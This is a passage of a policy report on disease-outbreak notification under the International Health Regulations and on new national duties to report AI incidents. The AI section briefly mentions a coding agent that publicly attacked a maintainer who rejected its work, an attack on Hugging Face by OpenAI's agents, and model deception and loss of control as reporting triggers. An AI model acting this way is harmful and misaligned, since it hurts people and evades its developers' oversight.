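Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the country is tied to the others, γ is the cost of giving aid, and λ is the cost of imposing bans. When ties are closer, the other countries give more aid, because they suffer along with the country, and impose fewer bans, because bans would hurt them too.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ = 3 and λ = 2. A country with α = 0.5 that reports receives 0.5 in aid and loses 0.25 to bans, for a total loss of 0.75. It would lose 1 if it stayed silent, so it reports. An isolated country with α = 0 would receive 0.33 in aid and lose 0.5 to bans if it reported. Its total loss would be 1.17, compared with 1 if it stayed silent, so it does not report. With these values, a country is better off reporting only if α exceeds 0.2.

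If the WHO will reveal the outbreak anyway, the isolated country loses 1.17 whether or not it reports, plus a little reputation if others catch it hiding the outbreak, so it reports too. The power to publish raises q, the chance of discovery in the earlier model, but does not reduce the harm from disclosure, so the isolated country is worse off than when it could keep the outbreak secret.

The model predicts that the reform would increase reporting most among isolated states. To test this, Ge counted *Disease Outbreak News* reports for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and measured each country's isolation by how much its United Nations votes differed from those of the United States. After 2005, reports increased more for countries that voted unlike the United States than for those that voted like it. Voting differently from China or Russia had no such effect.

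The WHO no longer needed a government's consent to publish a report, so the count could rise without any government becoming more candid. Ge removed reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. The size of the effect is less certain, since the estimate is more than four times as large with the fullest adjustment for national trends as in the simplest version. Ge also measures the effect from 2005, partly because governments had already learned from SARS that the WHO might override them. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the effect of the new rules hard to separate from that of SARS.

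### H1N1 and Ebola

The 2009 influenza pandemic was the first large test of the regulations. The United States and Mexico notified the WHO of potential emergencies, and focal points around the world then reported confirmed and suspected cases daily. On 25 April the Director-General declared the first public health emergency of international concern. On 28 April PAHO held a teleconference with health officials and ministers from 26 countries, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

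The IHR worked well that spring as a system for passing on news. However, *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* recounts that the declaration drew criticism for spreading unnecessary fear and that several members did not follow the WHO's recommendations.

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa exposed different weaknesses. It began in Guinea in December 2013, but doctors did not identify the virus until March 2014, so for about three months nobody knew what to notify. The WHO announced the outbreak that March but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months later. Faster notification by Guinea's government would not have shortened either delay by much.

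Later inquiries were all critical, and some concluded that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the roughly 11,000 deaths. A duty to notify cannot make up for a clinic's lack of a laboratory, or oblige anyone to act on a notification.

### Restrictions as a penalty for reporting

In both cases about a quarter of the world's states imposed trade or travel restrictions against the WHO's advice. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that the prospect of such restrictions gives a state a reason to hide an outbreak, because other states cannot credibly promise to refrain from excessive measures once they know about it. Other governments may sincerely favour open borders in advance, but after a report each faces its own frightened public. In her later work, *Concealing Disease*, she objects that policy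 has concentrated on improving surveillance and largely ignored the incentives to conceal.

During the 2009 pandemic, 47 states restricted trade or travel although the WHO had advised that this would not stop the disease. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, explains these restrictions as political cover, which leaders use to avoid losing support at home. If she is right, better scientific advice will not change much, since a ban can protect a leader's standing even if it prevents no infections. Ge cites evidence that the WHO's guidance against bans weakens public support for them, which might reduce their political benefit, but also a finding that this guidance has often been unclear and inconsistent.

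Using data from the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Worsnop argues that declaring an emergency can encourage border restrictions when governments face no penalty for ignoring the WHO's advice. This effect is hard to separate from that of the outbreak's severity, because the WHO declares emergencies when outbreaks are going badly and governments might have closed their borders anyway. In either case, a health minister deciding whether to report an outbreak has reason to fear a declaration.

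Article 43 is the IHR's main defence against such restrictions, and it is weak. It allows states to go beyond the WHO's recommendations if their measures are based on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that significantly interferes with traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers or delaying them for more than 24 hours, must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can then ask the state to reconsider, and the affected country can ask for consultations, but the restricting state may decline to change anything.

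The IHR contain no sanctions, so a government faces no penalty under them for reporting late or for overreacting to a report. A state can take a complaint to mediation and then, if both sides agree, to arbitration, but according to Villarreal no dispute about these obligations has reached a court or tribunal.

Defenders of Article 43 can reply that some restrictions are justified. Ge cites research that finds border controls effective early in an outbreak, which is also when a notification arrives. If the rules banned these controls outright, states would have to accept infections to preserve another country's incentive to report, and few would comply. Compensating the reporting country would avoid that problem, but the WHO has little money for it. Member states' fixed dues cover less than a fifth of its budget, and donors earmark nine-tenths of the voluntary contributions, so its help is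 mostly technical advice.

Even strict enforcement of Article 43 would not have kept West Africa connected during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, because the article binds governments and much of the isolation came from companies. According to *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*, state decisions only partly explain why travel stopped, since the travel industry made many of the cuts for its own reasons. An airline that decides not to fly to a country breaks no WHO rule.

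## China's early COVID-19 reports and the changes to the health rules

At the end of 2019 a new coronavirus began to spread in Wuhan, China. The WHO heard about it one day after the city sent its first urgent notices to hospitals, but the Director-General did not declare an emergency until a month later. Governments have argued ever since about whether China broke the IHR during those weeks. The case against China is weak on the first notice, which was at most a few days late, and much stronger on the information China should have sent afterward.

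### From the first patients to the declaration

The fullest account is *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The WHO's member states requested the review, and former prime minister of New Zealand Helen Clark and former president of Liberia Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led it. On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatment. Three days later, a provincial hospital reported several unexplained cases to its district's disease control centre, according to the Chinese government's white paper, as summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*.

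On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent two urgent notices to the city's hospitals. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* records that the notices leaked online. The next morning the business news outlet Finance Sina reported on one of them. A machine translation of its article appeared on ProMED-mail, where the WHO's scanning system picked it up. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control also saw the press reports and wrote to the WHO asking for more information. That afternoon the Wuhan commission published a bulletin about 27 cases, and the WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website.

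The WHO therefore learned of the outbreak by three routes on one day, and none of them was a message from the Chinese government. In its first public timeline, in April, the WHO (2020) said that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases, but did not specify to whom. A revised version in June made clear that WHO staff had found the commission's statement themselves. Medical Xpress (2020) reported the change at a time when President Trump was accusing the organisation of being too easy on Beijing.

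The remaining dates come mainly from the Independent Panel and the revised timeline in WHO (2020). The table lists each step with the relevant rule and the number of days from 31 December.

| Date | Event | IHR rule | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors send a sample to a private laboratory | Annex 1: capacity to detect unusual disease | −7 |
| 27 December | A hospital reports cases to its district | Annex 1: local reporting | −4 |
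| 30 December | Wuhan alerts its hospitals | Annex 2: the test for notification | −1 |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak | Article 9: unofficial reports | 0 |
| 1 January | The WHO asks China for information | Article 10, if this was a verification request | 1 |
| 3 January | China briefs the WHO on 44 cases | Article 10, and possibly Article 6: notification | 3 |
| 5 January | The WHO informs all governments | Article 11: information from the WHO to states | 5 |
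| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public | Article 6: follow-up information | 11 |
| 13 January | Thailand reports a case in a traveller from Wuhan | Article 9: imported cases | 13 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm spread between people | Article 6: follow-up information | 20 |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee cannot agree | Article 12: declaring an emergency | 22–23 |
| 30 January | The Director-General declares an emergency | Article 12 | 30 |

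The emergency committee's 15 independent experts could not reach a conclusion on 22 January because they had limited information, and the next day they split evenly. Several objected that they could only recommend an emergency or no emergency, with no level of warning in between. When they met again on 30 January, 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases. In four of those countries the virus had spread from person to person, which removed the main doubt about whether it could spread abroad.

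### Was the first notice late?

China had 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 hours to report it, or about three days in total. Whether it met this deadline depends on when the three days began. The calculation below counts whole days and treats the briefing of 3 January as the notification.

| Start of the assessment period | Assessment due | Notification due | Briefing of 3 January |
|---|---|---|---|
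| 27 December: hospital informs the district | 29 December | 30 December | 4 days late |
| 30 December: city alerts its hospitals | 1 January | 2 January | 1 day late |
| 31 December: national team reaches Wuhan | 2 January | 3 January | On time |

The 48-hour limit applies to assessment by national authorities, so the first of these dates is the least likely. An inspection team from China's National Health Commission was in Wuhan on 31 December, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. Officials in Beijing had presumably heard of the outbreak at least a few hours earlier, so the briefing probably came on the deadline or a day after it.

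China had strong grounds to notify the WHO. The Wuhan bulletin described 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin, some of them severe, which is enough for two "yes" answers in the Annex 2 test, on seriousness and on unusual events. A laboratory report that circulated among Wuhan doctors on 30 December also identified the SARS coronavirus. The virus was actually a new relative of it, but SARS is notifiable without the test, so the suspicion was a good reason to call the WHO at once.

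It is also unclear whether the briefing counts as a notification. China gave it in answer to the WHO's questions, whereas Article 6 calls for governments to report without being asked. If an answer does not count, China notified the WHO even later, or never made a separate notification.

Whether China complied with the verification procedure also depends on disputed dates. The Independent Panel dates the formal request under Article 10 to 3 January, and China replied that day. But the WHO had already asked for information on 1 and 2 January, and the Congressional Research Service writes that on 31 December WHO headquarters had told the office in China to seek verification. If the 24-hour limit ran from the 1 January request, the reply was due on 2 January and came about a day late. The South China Morning Post reported that Michael Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, defended China in July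 2020, telling reporters that countries have 24 to 48 hours and that China had made contact as soon as the WHO asked for verification. However, Article 10 allows only 24 hours for a first reply.

China defends itself by citing the unknown cause of the disease, the public bulletin of 31 December and the regular updates it says it gave from 3 January. The first point carries some weight, because doctors see pneumonia every winter and a hospital needs time to notice that several cases do not fit the usual pattern. The bulletin is weaker evidence. A public notice does not count as notifying the WHO, and the city published it only after its internal notices had reached the press, so nobody can tell whether it would have published it without the leak.

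Even on the least favourable count, China was days late with COVID-19, compared with more than two months for SARS. Delays of this size were also common. WHO reported to the World Health Assembly that there were significant delays in states' answers to its verification requests during 2020, as in earlier years.

### What came after the first notice

The IHR require a state's follow-up information to be timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed. An Associated Press investigation published on 2 June 2020, based on internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings, described how far China had fallen short of this in January. The WHO was publicly praising China's openness while its officials complained privately that they were getting too little information to plan with. The WHO's representative in Beijing said they sometimes received news 15 minutes before state television broadcast it.

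The delay in publishing the genome is the easiest to measure. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of it by 2 January, nine days before any sequence became public. A laboratory in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an American database, on 5 January, and it appeared six days later. In 2024, a committee of the US House of Representatives released documents showing that a researcher in Beijing had sent GenBank a nearly identical sequence on 28 December. GenBank's staff asked her for missing technical details, did not receive them and never published the sequence. The first public sequence therefore appeared 14 days after the first submission, although the missing details account for part of that delay.

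According to the Associated Press, Chinese authorities had forbidden laboratories to publish about the virus without permission. The Shanghai team released its sequence on 11 January anyway, through an Australian colleague, and officials closed its laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The national authorities then shared their own sequences.

Other countries needed the genome to build tests. The WHO published its first laboratory protocol for detecting the virus on 13 January, two days after the sequence appeared. If the sequence had come out on 2 January, tests might have been available outside China more than a week earlier. Sequencing was much faster by 2020 than during the SARS outbreak, so the quicker publication that China's defenders can cite reflects better laboratory technology more than government openness. The new genome came out within two weeks of the first public alert,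 while scientists did not publish the SARS genome until April 2003, about five months after that outbreak began.

China was also slow to share information about patients. It gave the WHO a more complete list of cases on 16 January, 13 days after the first briefing. Wuhan had meanwhile gone nearly two weeks without announcing a new case.

The most serious dispute is about spread between people. Doctors had reasons to suspect it early. In late December, a woman who had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, where investigators first looked for the source, fell ill, as did her husband and son, who had not been there. Two later studies linked only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to the market. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes spread between people in December as very likely, but bases that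 judgement partly on studies that nobody had in January.

By mid-January, officials in Beijing were more worried than their public statements suggested. On 14 January, according to the Lowy Institute's timeline, national health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. The same day, the WHO passed on the preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". Six days later, Chinese experts confirmed such transmission on national television and said health workers were among the infected.

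The WHO's own messages were mixed. At a press briefing on 14 January it said limited spread between people was "certainly possible", but the tweet that most people saw gave only the reassuring Chinese finding. An analysis of the panel's chronology in *The Lancet* found that the WHO, too, could have presumed and confirmed the spread sooner, according to Tandon. The Associated Press suggests that the WHO was cautious because it might have lost what little information it was getting if it had criticised China openly. The WHO had the power to share what it knew over a government's objection, but it still depended on that government for further data.

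Wuhan's treatment of its doctors also did damage. On 30 December, Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist, warned colleagues in an online chat group. On 3 January, the same day that officials briefed the WHO, police reprimanded him for spreading false rumours. He died of COVID-19 in February. A national investigation later found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

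The IHR do not forbid governments from punishing doctors who speak out, although the WHO relies on such disclosures for its unofficial reports. A reprimand discourages other doctors from speaking, which lowers q, the chance of discovery. If the Wuhan notices had not leaked, the WHO might have learned of the outbreak considerably later.

### Would earlier notice have changed what other countries did?

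By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had both announced that they would screen incoming travellers, based only on a public bulletin and press reports. Most governments did far less, even when they had far more information. According to the Independent Panel's companion report, most countries still did not respond adequately after the declaration of 30 January. On 4 February the Director-General told the WHO's executive board that there was a "window of opportunity", with 176 cases outside China and more than 20,000 inside it. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's verdict that February 2020 was "a lost month".

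The panel thought that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days sooner. But Clark said that even then, given how little countries did, "we might still have ended up in the same place", as quoted in *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*.

Her doubt applies to the declaration and perhaps less to the information that came before it. Half the committee held back from supporting a declaration on 23 January, and several members cited a lack of information, so fuller data from China could have led to a declaration a week earlier. Governments that heard in mid-January that there was no clear evidence of spread between people also formed the impression that the outbreak was limited and centred on a market. First impressions can outlast the evidence for them, though we can't measure how much this one contributed to the inaction of February.

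If officials had been candid earlier, it would probably have made the most difference inside China. Wuhan had few restrictions on movement until the lockdown of 23 January, and residents were travelling widely at home and abroad ahead of the Lunar New Year. A modelling study by Lai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2020, estimated that China could have cut its cases by 66% if it had taken the same measures one week earlier (16 January), by 86% with two weeks (9 January) and by 95% with three (2 January). The simulation assumes people would have accepted such measures when hardly anyone had died, which is doubtful for the earliest date. Its results still imply that the nine days between the closed conference call and the lockdown led to many avoidable cases.

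This weakens the usual argument about notification, that late notice mainly harms the rest of the world. City officials who play down an outbreak also mislead their own residents, whether or not anyone has notified the WHO.

### Vague rules or poor compliance?

Two official reviews reported to the World Health Assembly in May 2021, and they put the emphasis in different places.

The Independent Panel blamed the system more than any country. It praised Wuhan's clinicians for spotting the outbreak quickly, but in its summary it called the formal procedures for notifying and declaring an emergency "much too slow" (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021). Some of the duties to share information were also too vague. The panel declined to assign specific blame in May, but it had been blunter in January, when an interim report concluded that local and national authorities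 in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about a dangerous outbreak immediately, without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. The Lancet analysis, whose lead author Sudhvir Singh had advised the panel, similarly argued for more precise duties and faster investigations. In the panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021), Singh argued that even hours of delay can be deadly.

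The IHR Review Committee, a group of experts that the Director-General had convened under the regulations, was less critical of the rules. It found most of them well designed and attributed many failures to governments that had applied them only in part, did not know them well enough or had deliberately ignored them. It added that the WHO had not fully used its existing powers. In his interim statement (WHO, 2020), the committee's chair had already raised some countries' reluctance to report early and the need for incentives. He also suggested that countries could review each other's preparedness, as they do with human rights.

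The timeline gives each review some support. More precise wording would have settled whether a request for information on 1 January triggered a 24-hour deadline, and whether a briefing counts as a notification. But the duty to send timely and accurate follow-up information was clear enough that the silence about the genome and new cases is hard to defend. Clearer wording would not have helped much there, because it is unlikely to sway officials who have forbidden laboratories to publish.

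The committee found a tension in the rules on travel. The WHO had recommended no travel restrictions when it declared the emergency, but Article 43 lets states adopt their own, and most states justified theirs by the novelty of the virus, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 174 countries, territories and areas had restrictions in place by 23 March 2020. It also describes a split among scholars, some of whom think indiscriminate closures violated the IHR, while others consider them a necessary part of preventing infection. Later evidence gives the second group some support, since countries that combined early restrictions with broad domestic measures were generally able to delay their epidemics.

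### The missing data on origins

The duty to supply information continued after the emergency declaration and extends to the source of a risk. Five years later, China had still not provided all the information the WHO wanted about the source of COVID-19. Radio Free Asia's *WHO calls on China to release all data on COVID-19 origins* (2025) reported that the WHO called for the data again on the anniversary of the outbreak and that Beijing dismissed the call.

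In June 2025 the WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from people who caught the virus early in the pandemic, more details about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, all of which the group had requested. The group judged that most of the available evidence pointed to the virus having passed to humans from bats, either directly or through another species. Without the laboratory information, it could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident.

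China maintains that it has shared more data than any other country. Neither this claim nor the advisory group's list proves that the missing records would incriminate anyone. A government may withhold records because they are embarrassing or incomplete, or because it resents the request. The IHR provide no way to find out, since the advisory group can only ask for the records.

### Bans on southern Africa after Omicron

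South Africa's experience in November 2021 was almost the reverse. Its scientists had built one of the better systems for sequencing the coronavirus, and in samples from that month they found a variant with an unusually large number of mutations. The earliest known confirmed case came from a sample taken on 9 November. South Africa reported the variant to the WHO 15 days later, on 24 November, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day.

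The British government announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that evening. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, and EU members agreed to suspend travel from the region. The United States barred most travellers from eight countries from 29 November and kept its ban for about a month. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

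Governments had an argument for acting fast, because nobody knew in the first days how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines worked against it, and even a short delay in its spread would have let them give more booster doses. But their choice of countries made little sense once more evidence came in. Dutch laboratories found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. It was therefore already in Europe when Europe closed its borders to southern Africa, and the Netherlands escaped the early bans because its laboratories had looked for the variant later.

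Omicron clearly shows the cost C rising with the quality of a country's surveillance. China was slow to share data in January 2020 and the IHR imposed no penalty, though China did face travel bans like everyone else. South Africa reported Omicron quickly and openly, and lost its flights within days. A health minister elsewhere comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that it was safest to sequence fewer samples.

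### What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments proposed more than 300 changes to the IHR after the pandemic. The United States, for example, suggested in January 2022 that the WHO should no longer have to consult a government before acting on unofficial reports, and that a government should have 48 hours to accept an offer of help. After two years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted a much more modest package by consensus on 1 June 2024. It took effect for most states on 19 September 2025.

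The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies to a public health emergency of international concern caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social and economic disruption, and it must need fast, coordinated action by whole governments. Each state must name a national authority, in addition to its focal point, to oversee how it carries out the IHR. A new committee of states will help members comply, but it can only advise. A financing mechanism is meant to direct more money to poorer countries for surveillance and preparedness.

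The amendments left the notification rules largely unchanged, including when the 24-hour period starts. The WHO still has to ask the government for verification and still cannot send investigators without its consent. The amendments do not compensate countries that lose trade by reporting, or penalize countries that impose excessive bans.

Very little in January 2020 would therefore have gone differently under the new text. The WHO would have learned of the outbreak in the same way on 31 December, and China would have faced the same deadlines. The committee members who wanted an intermediate warning on 23 January would still not have had one, because the new "pandemic emergency" level is above the existing international emergency, not below it. Governments might have done more in February if they had taken the stronger term more seriously, but they mostly waited even after the WHO had declared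 an international emergency.

Supporters of the amendments can reply that money for surveillance addresses slow detection, a more common cause of delay than concealment. This is probably right for poor countries, where weeks often pass before anyone recognises an outbreak. But the money does not address the problem in Wuhan, which had capable laboratories, or in South Africa, where detection by good laboratories led to the travel bans.

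### The American exit and the Pandemic Agreement

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments would let the WHO interfere with American policy during a pandemic. The amendments do not let the WHO order a lockdown or any other domestic measure, so the objection is about the influence the WHO's recommendations might have. Several other governments, including Italy's, rejected the amendments.

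President Trump had already begun to withdraw the United States from the WHO. His order of 20 January 2025 cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from its members' political influence. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice.

It is uncertain how leaving the WHO affects the American duty to notify. States outside the WHO can be parties to the IHR, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are, but the regulations do not specify what happens when a member leaves. American officials can still report outbreaks voluntarily, and their foreign counterparts will want them to, since the United States was one of the first two countries to report the 2009 influenza pandemic. But outside the WHO, American officials have less reason to expect others to tell them what its members learn.

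The remaining members have tried to deal with the exchange of samples and sequences in a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. The agreement leaves the duty to notify to the IHR. Its main innovation is a bargain in which countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. In the earlier model, this would raise B, the benefit of reporting, which the IHR amendments barely raise.

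Countries could not agree on the details of the bargain in 2025, so the assembly left them to an annex and asked negotiators to bring a text to its May 2026 session. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of access before they promise to share sequences, while countries with large drug industries worry about the burden on manufacturers. The agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

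## National duties to report AI incidents, 2024–2026

A government can warn other countries only about AI incidents it knows of, and it usually learns of them from the company running the system, if the company chooses to report them. Laws that require companies to report are new. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, with a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

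### What companies must report

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | A high-risk AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Regulator of the EU country where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
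| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
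| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | A cybersecurity incident above a set level of damage, with or without AI | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 for central state bodies; 4 for most other network operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority | Penalties under existing laws, heavier if late or concealed reports lead to serious damage |
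| China, national emergency plan | Public emergencies; AI safety is among the risks it names | None specific to AI companies | Higher levels of government | None specific to AI companies |

China has by far the shortest deadlines, but its reporting measures, in force since November 2025, concern cybersecurity in general. Companies have to report an incident only if the damage reaches a threshold, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The measures could therefore cover an AI agent that broke into a company's computers, but not a model that gave someone useful advice on making a pathogen. The government's emergency plan, revised in February 2025, sets out what officials should prepare for and adds no separate reporting duty for AI companies.

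The American laws apply to far fewer incidents. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. All developers of such models must report incidents, but the fine applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

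Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has copied the weights of its best model, and nobody has yet been harmed. If the developer follows the EU's Code of Practice, it has to report the theft by 6 March, because the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California does not yet require a report, because the theft of weights counts only once it has led to death or injury. In China, most companies have four hours to report if the loss is large enough. If criminals use the stolen model in May and people are hurt, California's duty to report begins when the developer discovers this, but the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

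In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to argue for stronger duties to share information. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office of the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the attack reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be.

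### How the European duties work

Article 73 is the most detailed of these rules. It applies to providers (the companies that put an AI system on the market) of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Because the 15 days run from awareness rather than from the end of an assessment, this limit is harder to stretch than the 24-hour deadline in the IHR.

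The two-day deadline applies to disrupted infrastructure and to "widespread infringements", which harm people in several EU countries. Providers have ten days to report a death, perhaps because the cause takes longer to establish. A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authorities then have seven days to act, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that their measures may include a product recall.

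Few companies have to do any of this yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but that article binds only providers of high-risk systems. Because the rules that make a system high-risk start on the later dates, the duty probably applies to no one until then. Even afterwards, the Act will generally cover a system that was on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly.

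Guidance has been late too. The Act required the Commission to explain Article 73 to companies by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't release a draft for comment until almost eight weeks after that date (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Article 55 matters more for frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

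Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists as 2, 5, 10 and 15 days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can dispute what "undue delay" means.

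Signatories also commit to look for incidents they have not noticed themselves, by following press reports, research papers and incident databases and by giving users a way to report problems. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company follows its first report with an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports have to cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. Unlike the nuclear convention, this arrangement supports learning from incidents as well as warning about them. The Commission's reporting template adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly more willing to disclose incidents.

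### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria of this kind would catch the incidents they are meant for. They wrote their own set, for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applied it to ten cases. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields, and kept eight:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
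2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and did the harm reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
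7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The third criterion follows the IHR's list of always-notifiable diseases. Gomez and colleagues also cite nuclear safety as a precedent for unconditional triggers, but the 1986 convention is a poor example because it leaves governments to judge whether a release could matter abroad. The fourth criterion comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that makes banks and other financial firms count related computer failures together.

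| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the Grok image generator made sexualised pictures of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
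| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | No severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
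| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |

"Alert" means that countries should share information or offer help, and "escalate" means that they need to coordinate. In principle, an alert resembles a notification, and an escalation resembles the start of a joint response.

The count of five escalations, two alerts and three discards is less clear-cut than it looks. The Grok and psychological-harm cases were escalated because each case's harms, taken together, counted as severe. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way of combining those scores. Under a strict reading of the criteria, there would be three escalations instead of five.

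It is also unclear why the espionage case triggered immediate escalation. People directed the operation, nobody stole Claude's weights, and it did not involve weapons of mass destruction, so it could qualify only under a generous reading of "loss of control". The case of the coding agent that turned on a maintainer looks closer to loss of control, yet it triggered only an alert. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases.

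The sample is small. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and judged them by their own framework, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. None of the three discarded cases was simply too minor to matter, so the test provides little evidence of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The test is more useful for finding faults in reporting rules than for measuring how well the eight criteria perform.

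### Incidents the rules would miss

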